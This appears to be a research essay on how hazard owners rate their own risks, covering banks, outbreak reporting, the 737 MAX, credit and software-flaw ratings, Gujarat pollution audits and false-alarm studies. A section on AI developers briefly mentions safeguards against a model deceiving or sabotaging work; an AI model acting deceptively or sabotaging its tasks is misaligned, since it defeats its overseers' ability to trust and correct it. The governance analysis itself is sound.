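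Losses in a sudden crisis can exceed even an honest estimate, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change in the sample, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter.

The regulations offered a way to separate the effect of incentives from that of bad modelling. A bank with up to four excess losses in the past year was in the regulators' green zone. A fifth moved it to the yellow zone, which brought closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four therefore had a strong reason to report cautiously, while a bank with five had already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold went on to have almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just under it. The quality of their models is unlikely to have differed so sharply.

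This is the best evidence of the three that banks adjusted their reports strategically, though it comes from only 16 banks. The penalty for under-reporting came later, and only if markets moved against the bank, so a bank that badly needs capital now may accept the risk of needing more next year.

### What an outbreak announcement costs

Banks know in advance what a higher estimate will cost them, but a government doesn't know what reporting an outbreak will cost, because other governments decide whether to restrict its trade and travel.

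When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*). That was far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health care and lost work. When plague broke out in India in 1994, several countries immediately imposed stricter barriers to travel and goods than the International Health Regulations allowed. *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note, lists both outbreaks among the reasons that countries began revising the regulations in 1995.

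The revised treaty lets WHO advise countries against such barriers, but 47 of its 193 member states ignored that advice and restricted trade or travel during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, found that democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose restrictions and the fastest to act. Worsnop argues that an elected government that could not cope with an outbreak wants to show voters it is doing something. Mexico, where the virus emerged, lost $2.3 billion in trade in spring 2009.

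WHO's declarations may trigger these barriers. More than 40 countries restricted travel during the West African Ebola epidemic, but only two did so before WHO declared an emergency in August 2014. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that the most new barriers came in the two weeks after the declaration, even after accounting for the epidemic's severity and media attention. The declaration's effect is hard to isolate in a single epidemic, but the finding supports the fear of border closures that made WHO's committee hesitate to declare an emergency in the Congo in 2019.

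### Do these losses deter reporting?

Laxminarayan and Malani modelled a government's choice of whether to report an outbreak. Reporting brings sanctions but also medical help, which makes a full epidemic less likely. If sanctions would cost $500 million, an epidemic would cost $2,000 million, and help would cut the chance of an epidemic from 40% to 20%, then the help is worth $400 million (0.2 × 2,000). That is less than the sanctions would cost, so the government does not report the outbreak.

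Sanctions don't always discourage reporting. If rumours have already led other countries to impose restrictions costing $200 million, an official report adds only $300 million, and the government gains by reporting. Fines for concealment work less well in the model, because WHO can usually prove concealment only after the outbreak has become an epidemic and the country has already suffered heavy losses. A government can also avoid having to decide whether to report by not looking for disease. More reliable tests may not help either, because they can raise the trade losses that follow a truthful report, according to the published version of the model in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011).

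Meningitis in Africa offered a test because the consequences of reporting it changed twice. In 1988, after an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring vaccination, which many pilgrims could not afford. Countries that reported meningitis risked having their pilgrims singled out. From 1996, an international programme offered subsidised vaccine to countries that documented an outbreak.

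*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracked reports from 54 African countries. Compared with the earlier trend, an extra 5% of countries stopped reporting any cases each year after the Saudi rule. After the vaccine programme began, an extra 6.2% started reporting each year. The decline in reporting was largest in countries with a history of few cases, which could most plausibly claim to have none. This suggests concealment more than a real fall in disease.

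The evidence for the reward's effect is stronger than for the penalty's. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a comparison, the decline shrank to 3.4% a year and was only weakly significant, while the later rise remained. But the vaccine programme also introduced standard reporting methods, which may account for some of the rise. The data cannot show whether officials hid known cases or stopped looking for new ones.

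Annual counts are a poor measure of delay, which may be the more common problem. China told WHO about the new disease later called SARS in early February 2003, more than two months after officials in Guangdong province reported a cluster of cases to Beijing. It did not let WHO teams into the province until April. *Concealing Disease*, a study of how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found that delays occurred because countries were unwilling to report as well as because they were unable to. Inability still matters a great deal. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists described political obstacles, but also shortages of staff and laboratory tests.

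### The 737 MAX

Aircraft makers classify each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the class determines how reliable the system must be. Under American certification guidance, a "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

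Boeing had to classify a fault in MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. It rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. At that level, Boeing could let MCAS depend on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, on each of two flights, false readings from one sensor repeatedly set off MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

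Indonesia's accident investigators, who examined the first crash, concluded in 2019 that a classification above major should have ruled out reliance on a single sensor. They also found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidance but were wrong. One reason, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, was that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator without simulating the sensor fault. The pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and other alerts that the fault would also set off.

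In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives found evidence that Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption, so the assumption may not have been just optimistic judgement. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. The committee also described strong commercial pressure. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more training.

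None of this proves that Boeing chose "major" to save money. The second sensor was already on the plane, so using it would have required little extra hardware. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that its employees had deceived the regulator about MCAS, but the charge concerned pilot training, not the hazard classification. The commercial pressure may have mattered mainly because it gave Boeing little reason to question a convenient assumption. The regulator had also delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees.

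### Keeping the rating and changing the obligation

An AI developer writes both its rating scale and the duties attached to each level. Unlike a bank or an aircraft maker, it can therefore keep a high rating and dispute what the rating requires, or rewrite the requirement.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accepted that rating. But it alleged that at that rating, OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI may have broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires a developer to follow its own published framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

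OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that OpenAI had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had both High hacking ability and the ability to act alone over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability.

This reply made the obligation depend on another rating that OpenAI set itself. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, so this second rating involved at least as much judgement as the first. OpenAI may well have intended this reading when it wrote the rule, but outsiders cannot easily check that, and a company that discovers an ambiguity just before a release has an obvious reason to prefer the less demanding interpretation.

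Anthropic changed its obligations openly. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, also published in February 2026, no longer makes this a general commitment. Anthropic still expects to delay development in some cases, mainly if it is ahead of its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

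Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that one company alone might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments. It added that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

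The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. By 2026 the promise was harder to keep, because models were closer to the thresholds and Anthropic had much more business to lose. A promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and that is when Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic at least made the change publicly, whereas when a bank shades its estimates, outsiders have to discover it from later losses.

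Weaker obligations may also lead owners to rate more honestly. In the threshold model, an owner who loses less by declaring will declare on weaker evidence. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, nine months after it dropped the general promise to pause. Outsiders cannot know whether it would have made the same announcement if doing so had required it to stop training.

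## Do independent raters give more accurate ratings?

Independent raters were much more accurate in a randomised trial in India, but the trial also paid them better and checked their work. Evidence from credit ratings is less favourable, because changing who pays often shifts the ratings up or down without clearly making them more accurate. In software security, the organisations that report flaws and a US government database disagree on most severity scores, but software makers do not consistently give lower scores.

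Evidence on whether independent raters are more accurate should come from cases where the hazard stays the same and only the rater, or whoever pays the rater, changes. We cannot answer the question by comparing INES with the Torino scale, because nuclear accidents and asteroids differ in much more than who rates them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year and measure pollution in the factory's air and water emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. Factories paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit cost about $800 at the textile plants that made up most of the industry studied. Some auditors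 probably did not take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions. They put 233 of these, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
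- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

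Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. The repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
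| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The 39% in the table suggests that some false reporting continued. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from choosing auditors who were more honest.

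Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system explain part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of plants within the limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

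The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The improvement might have come from plants no longer choosing their auditors, from the higher fee, or from the fear of a repeat reading. Reported pollution jumped at these plants when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered, but auditors had already been more truthful in the first year. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business even with some repeat readings. If auditors were assigned at random but paid too little, they would still skip measurements. The trial is therefore strong evidence for independence combined with checking, but much weaker evidence for independence alone.

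Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. India's 2025 national audit rules are looser. They forbid financial ties between auditors and the industries they audit, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that a company can still hire its own auditor, and that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines.

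### When borrowers began paying for credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay the rating agencies. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category, and the gap disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points,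 saving its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, meaning those that probably brought in higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though, since S&P's earlier ratings could have been too low. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. One likely reason is that an issuer with a contract is more willing to show the agency private information. Both studies can be right, because the payment may have given S&P both a reason to be generous and better information. The same trade-off arises when owners rate their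 own hazards.

More recent comparisons do not favour either payment system. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate.

Investors can want generous ratings too. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) found that Egan-Jones rated companies more optimistically, and less accurately, when more of its clients held their bonds. Many institutions are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain rating, so a generous rating lets them buy riskier bonds that pay more. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), people acting as raters also tended to give ratings that suited their investor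 client, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

A second rater may still improve the first one's work. S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies, according to CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014). Issuers still paid S&P, but anyone could now compare its ratings with a competitor's.

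### Private ratings for life insurers

American life insurers are an example of investors who pay for ratings and also gain from high ones. Like banks, they must hold more capital against riskier assets, but the amount depends on a rating agency's grade instead of their own models. In 2021, regulators replaced six broad risk categories with 20 narrow ones. Bonds rated AAA and A− had previously required the same capital, but after the change each small step up in the rating could save the insurer money.

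Insurers then bought many more bonds with private letter ratings, which the rating agency shows only to regulators and the investor who pays for them. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of these bonds among life insurers' bonds grew from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. The insurers whose capital requirements rose most under the new rules increased their holdings of these bonds most.

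The private ratings also look generous. When a company issued both privately and publicly rated bonds in the same quarter, the capital requirement, as a share of the bond's value, was about 1.9 percentage points lower for the privately rated bonds. Yet privately rated bonds paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, as if investors thought them riskier.

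Interest rates alone exaggerate the problem, because investors also demand more interest on bonds that are hard to sell. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, therefore looked at actual defaults between 2020 and 2025. Privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated ones with the same grade. The difference was equivalent to one rating notch, such as the step from A to A−, overall, and three notches among investment-grade bonds, the ones rated safest.

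The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, has an office that rates some of the investments insurers hold. The NAIC found 109 securities that this office had rated and that later received private ratings paid for by the owner. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, and the gap was larger at small agencies (3.01 notches) than at large ones (1.9).

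KBRA, a rating agency with a commercial interest in the dispute, objected that insurers held 8,152 privately rated securities, so 109 was a small sample. The sample's selection is a bigger problem than its size. An insurer has the most reason to seek a private rating when it expects that rating to be better than the regulator's, so the average gap across all 8,152 could well be smaller. The NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025 amid arguments between the agencies. Drexler and Polacek's default counts are better evidence because they can be used without assuming that the regulator's office was right.

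All these raters were outside companies, and none of them owned the bonds. Their accuracy seems to depend less on that independence than on whether the paying customer wants an accurate rating or a high one. An investor whose only concern is losing money wants accuracy, but an insurer trying to save capital may prefer a lenient rating.

### Two scores for the same software flaw

Software flaws allow a much larger comparison. When someone discovers a security flaw, an authorised organisation gives it an identification number and often a severity score from 0 to 10. That organisation may be the company that makes the software (the vendor) or an outsider such as a security research group. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) often scores the same flaw under the same rules.

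The two scores usually differ. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) analysed 43,997 flaws that had both scores, which conflicted for 26,931 of them (61%).

If owners played down their own flaws, vendors would score well below the database. A regression by Zhang and colleagues puts vendors who disagree with the database roughly 0.3 points below it, before small adjustments for things like the length of the flaw's description. Zhang and colleagues report that these vendors score about 1.2 points higher than the database, but 1.2 is the difference between vendors and other kinds of issuer, and it has to be added to the model's baseline, which is about 1.5 points below the database. The remaining gap is too small, and the model too rough, to show that vendors tend to score higher or lower than the database.

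By the same calculation, security researchers' scores are about 2.6 points below the database's, or about 1.8 points when the researchers publish first, although they have no product to protect. Owning the product therefore does not explain the largest gap. The model's factors together account for only 12% of the variation in the size of the disagreements.

### Why raters disagree without bias

Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD and six issuers why their scores differed. Often the NVD's analysts knew less about the flaw. Vendors can study their own code, while the analysts may have only a short public description and many other flaws to score. When important facts are missing, they may assume the worst case. A vendor that knows an attack is difficult can then give a lower and more accurate score.

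Raters can also make different assumptions. A company that ships its version of Linux with an extra security feature switched on may reasonably score a flaw lower than someone who doesn't assume that protection. Some flaws allow both an easy attack that does little damage and a hard one that does a lot. One rater may score the more damaging attack alone, while another combines features of both into a single score.

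Even one rater can be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with identical descriptions, weakness types and products. Microsoft rated flaws within the same group differently in 75 of them, and the NVD did so in 62. Some of those flaws may have differed in ways the descriptions left out, but part of the disagreement between two raters probably comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

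Raters may also agree on an inaccurate rating. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had carried out a real attack on runC, a tool for keeping programs isolated from each other, to score the flaw they had exploited. Four organisations had already scored it. The NVD and one company, Canonical, had rated the attack simple, while two other companies had rated it complex. The analysts agreed that it was simple, but they also found that an attacker first needed full administrator rights inside the isolated program. All four organisations had scored the flaw as requiring lower rights or none. The analysts ran their test on Canonical's own version of Linux, so their view of the attack's complexity might not hold on other systems.

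Some issuers may also copy the NVD's score when they can see it. The odds of a conflict were about eight times higher when the issuer published its score before the NVD than when the NVD went first, though the effect was smaller for vendors. Zhang and colleagues also found much closer agreement after January 2025, but for that period they counted flaws the NVD never scored as agreements.

### How would anyone know which rating was right?

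The researchers in Gujarat could catch a false reading because somebody could measure the same chimney again ten days later. Bond ratings take longer to test, but enough borrowers default for patterns to appear, which is also how Behn and colleagues showed that German banks had underestimated their risks. Nobody can check the rating of a rare catastrophe by repeating a measurement or by looking for patterns in past cases.

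Suppose a plant's owner puts the chance of a major accident at 1 in 1,000 a year, and an outsider puts it at 1 in 100. The chance of 50 years without an accident is 95% if the owner is right (0.999⁵⁰) and 61% if the outsider is (0.99⁵⁰). Fifty years without an accident are about 1.6 times as likely under the owner's estimate, which is very weak evidence for it. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 after about 330 years without an accident.

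Watching 330 similar plants for one year would give the same evidence, if the same two raters had assessed them all and no single cause could damage many of them at once. Accuracy is therefore easier to judge for hazards that come in large numbers. AI developers release far fewer models, each different from the last, and they change the safeguards along with the models. METR and Anthropic have disagreed about how close Anthropic was to one of its thresholds, and no default or repeat reading will show which was right.

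Researchers can test raters on smaller, more frequent events, such as minor leaks at nuclear plants, but a good record on these may not carry over to disasters. For example, judged by the trading losses that Begley and colleagues studied, the banks' risk estimates looked cautious in calm years but were far too low in the financial crisis.

Bias in ratings is easier to detect than inaccuracy. If a rater gives lower hazard ratings to clients who chose it than to similar clients assigned to it at random, its incentives are affecting its ratings, and researchers can see this without knowing the true hazard level. But the comparison does not show which set of ratings is closer to the truth. Jiang and colleagues interpreted the rise in S&P's ratings after 1974 as bias, while the 2014 study attributed it to better information, and researchers could compare the two explanations only by using later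 defaults.

The Gujarat result applies most directly to the measurements behind a rating. An outsider can repeat a radiation reading, or rerun an AI developer's test on the same model, to check whether the owner reported the result honestly. The auditors in the trial only had to report numbers and compare them with a legal limit. They did not have to decide whether an outbreak was "extraordinary" or whether a model gave "meaningful" help with a weapon, so the trial offers no evidence that independent raters make those judgements more accurately.

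Outside raters of catastrophic risks are also held to account less than the auditors were. An auditor in Gujarat who made up a reading could be caught within weeks and lose pay. An outsider who rates a catastrophic risk too low or too high may keep a good reputation for decades because nothing happens to reveal the mistake.

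## Do people stop listening when a rating is later lowered?

Officials who hesitate to declare a high level often fear having to lower it later. If a rating is raised and then lowered without a disaster, people may trust the next warning less or ignore it, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

A single downgrade with a clear explanation probably does little harm. A run of false alarms can make people less likely to act, though field studies differ on how much, and some find no effect. Most of this evidence comes from tornado and frost warnings, which last for hours, so it applies only loosely to ratings that stand for weeks or months. No study appears to have tested whether people accept a downgrade more readily from an outsider than from the owner of the hazard.

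### What counts as crying wolf?

The shepherd boy in the fable knows there is no wolf, so his warning is an inflated rating, one set higher than the evidence supports. People also accuse raters of crying wolf after an ordinary false alarm, when a siren sounds and no harm follows, and after a justified downgrade, when a rater lowers a reasonable rating because better evidence has arrived. For example, level 3 was the right rating for the asteroid 2024 YR4 when its chance of impact was above 1%, and level 0 was right four weeks later.

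When no disaster follows a high rating, the public has to guess why. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 Americans what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them said that forecasters had lied. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction.

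Even a perfect rater will often seem to raise false alarms. In the threshold model, the hazard will not occur after 98 of every 100 declarations made right at the 2% threshold.

One false alarm is weak evidence against a rater. Suppose a good rater's warnings come true 20% of the time and a bad rater's 5% of the time, and someone initially thinks a rater is equally likely to be good or bad. After one false alarm, the chance that the rater is good drops from 50% to 46%. After five in a row, it is 30%. It is reasonable for people to lose some trust after false alarms, but they should lose it slowly.

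### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported the classic experiments in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants watched a clock and waited for a strong electric shock, which the experimenter then cancelled. When a similar threat followed, their heart rate and skin response showed less fear than before. Fear fell more when the first threat had seemed very likely and when the second closely resembled it. Telling people afterwards why the shock had been cancelled did not restore the threat's credibility.

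That last result seems to conflict with common advice to officials. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing for people who issue warnings, says that response usually does not fall after a single false alarm if the public understands why it happened. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, made a similar point about nuclear power plants. The result and the advice can both be right, because Breznitz measured fear, not action, and someone who is less afraid may still leave the house when a siren sounds.

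*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) measured whether people responded to alarms. While 138 students worked on other tasks, alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of all alarms when only a quarter were true. This is a poor strategy when missing a real event does serious harm, because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms, with no way of telling which are real, will miss three-quarters of the real ones.

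LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether fewer false alarms would help. Students played the manager of a road company who decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so salting made sense when the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. The experimenters varied how readily a computer recommended salting. Some students also saw the probability of a freeze. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the detailed results.

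| Chance of a freeze at which the computer advised salt | Nights it advised salt, out of 60 | Share that were false alarms | Freezes it missed, out of 18 | Trust with advice only (1 to 6) | Trust with advice and probability (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

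Trust was somewhat higher when there were fewer false alarms, which suggests a small cry-wolf effect. Students followed the computer's advice less closely at the lowest and highest thresholds, perhaps because at 40% it missed most of the freezes. Among students who saw only the advice, moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality.

Showing students the probability worked better. With the threshold at 20%, it reduced the average expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991 and made them more likely to follow the advice. It also seemed to raise trust, though that difference could have been due to chance. A "30% chance of a freeze" means the roads will probably stay clear, so a mild night does not contradict the forecast.

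*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also found that flat recommendations to take precautions were less effective than probabilities, because their false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that gave both had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the recommendation took account of risk did not seem to be a substitute for giving the numbers. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes research in which people understood the likelihood of a tornado better, and trusted the warning more, when it included probabilities than when it only outlined the area at risk.

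These results support scales like the Torino scale, which comes with a published probability. But the participants risked a few dollars at most, and the experiments on frost and shocks used many quick rounds or a very artificial threat. The experiments show that false alarms can change behaviour, but they don't show how much one lowered rating would matter to a town.

### Tornado warnings and deaths

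About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared local false-alarm rates with deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) higher.

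This is the most worrying evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it concerns deaths rather than questionnaire answers. But it is indirect, since Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) matched a large regional survey to the National Weather Service's records of warnings and tornadoes. People's experience of errors partly explained how accurate they thought the warnings were. Those who thought the warnings less accurate trusted the service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Missed tornadoes also damaged trust, so a forecaster cannot protect it just by warning less often. The evidence on taking shelter is the weakest, because people were answering about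 an imaginary warning.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. A local false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate they perceived. Jauernic and van den Broeke had earlier found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek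 shelter.

### Why the surveys disagree

People have little idea how often tornado warnings are wrong. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated an average false-alarm rate of 39%, but the true rate in their counties averaged about 87%, and their estimates were unrelated to the true rates. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of their areas had rates above 50%.

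The National Weather Service does not announce which warnings were false, and someone sheltering in a basement cannot see whether a tornado touched down at the other end of the county. People seem to estimate how often warnings are false partly from their general opinion of the forecaster. Trainor and colleagues found that those who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer. The perceived rate therefore partly reflects trust, so comparing it with behaviour does not show how the false alarms themselves affected what people did.

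How common people think false alarms are may depend partly on how closely they follow warnings. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, but so were people who thought the alerts were accurate. One explanation is that people who follow warnings closely act on more of them and notice more of the false ones.

Using the actual false alarm rate avoids these problems but creates others. Trainor and colleagues' 804 respondents came from only 17 places, so other differences between those places, such as storm strength, could have produced the pattern. In Lim and colleagues' sample, about 30% of people lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been a false alarm. With so many counties at or near the maximum rate, a real effect would have been hard to detect.

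Lim and colleagues also asked how people would respond after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. They mostly felt relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning. These answers do not suggest that people resent being warned, though people tend to overstate how sensibly they will behave.

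Repeated warnings about slower hazards may work differently. Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* reports a survey of Australians in fire-prone areas, which found that "warning fatigue" reduced their attention to warnings. This fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined. If each new warning simply wore people down, fatigue should have grown as the season went on.

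### Four public downgrades

Tornado researchers can compare thousands of warnings, but the best-known cases in which raters publicly lowered a high rating are too few for a similar comparison, and hardly anyone measured trust before and after the change.

WHO declared H1N1 influenza an emergency in April 2009, and in June it raised a separate pandemic alert to phase 6, the top level. The phases described how widely a virus was spreading, not how ill it made people, but many people took the top level as a forecast of mass death. Some governments' vaccine contracts also depended on phase 6. Most patients recovered easily, governments were left with millions of unused doses, and WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010.

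Critics said the rating had been inflated. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on influenza drugs had taken money from companies that made the drugs. A report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly the same month accused WHO of a serious lack of transparency. In 2011 a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret, handling possible conflicts of interest poorly, and not giving a clear account of the pandemic's severity. WHO's Director-General had convened the review, so critics could question its independence too.

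The pandemic did cause harm, so it was not strictly a false alarm. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and Dawood and colleagues later estimated the true number in the first year at about 284,000, which is comparable to an ordinary influenza season, though the victims were younger. In *2012 Guestbook* (2012), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman listed WHO's reluctance to admit that the pandemic was mild among similar failings by health agencies. On that view, WHO's slowness to say that the danger had shrunk did more damage than the high rating.

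Bangerter and colleagues surveyed Swiss residents in spring 2009 and again in spring 2010, and found that trust in institutions had fallen. The survey cannot separate the effect of WHO's rating from the effects of the vaccination campaign or the press coverage, and it had no comparison group that had lived through a year without a pandemic.

In 1982, after strong earthquakes and ground swelling near the Californian ski resort of Mammoth Lakes, the US Geological Survey issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard", the lowest of its three levels. Many residents learned of it from the *Los Angeles Times*. No eruption followed, and business owners blamed the Survey for their losses. Voters removed county supervisors who had backed a second road out of town. The road, planned as an escape route, was named the Mammoth Scenic Loop. In 1983 the Survey replaced its three levels with a single, more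 serious one, so the notice disappeared without anyone announcing that the volcano had become safer.

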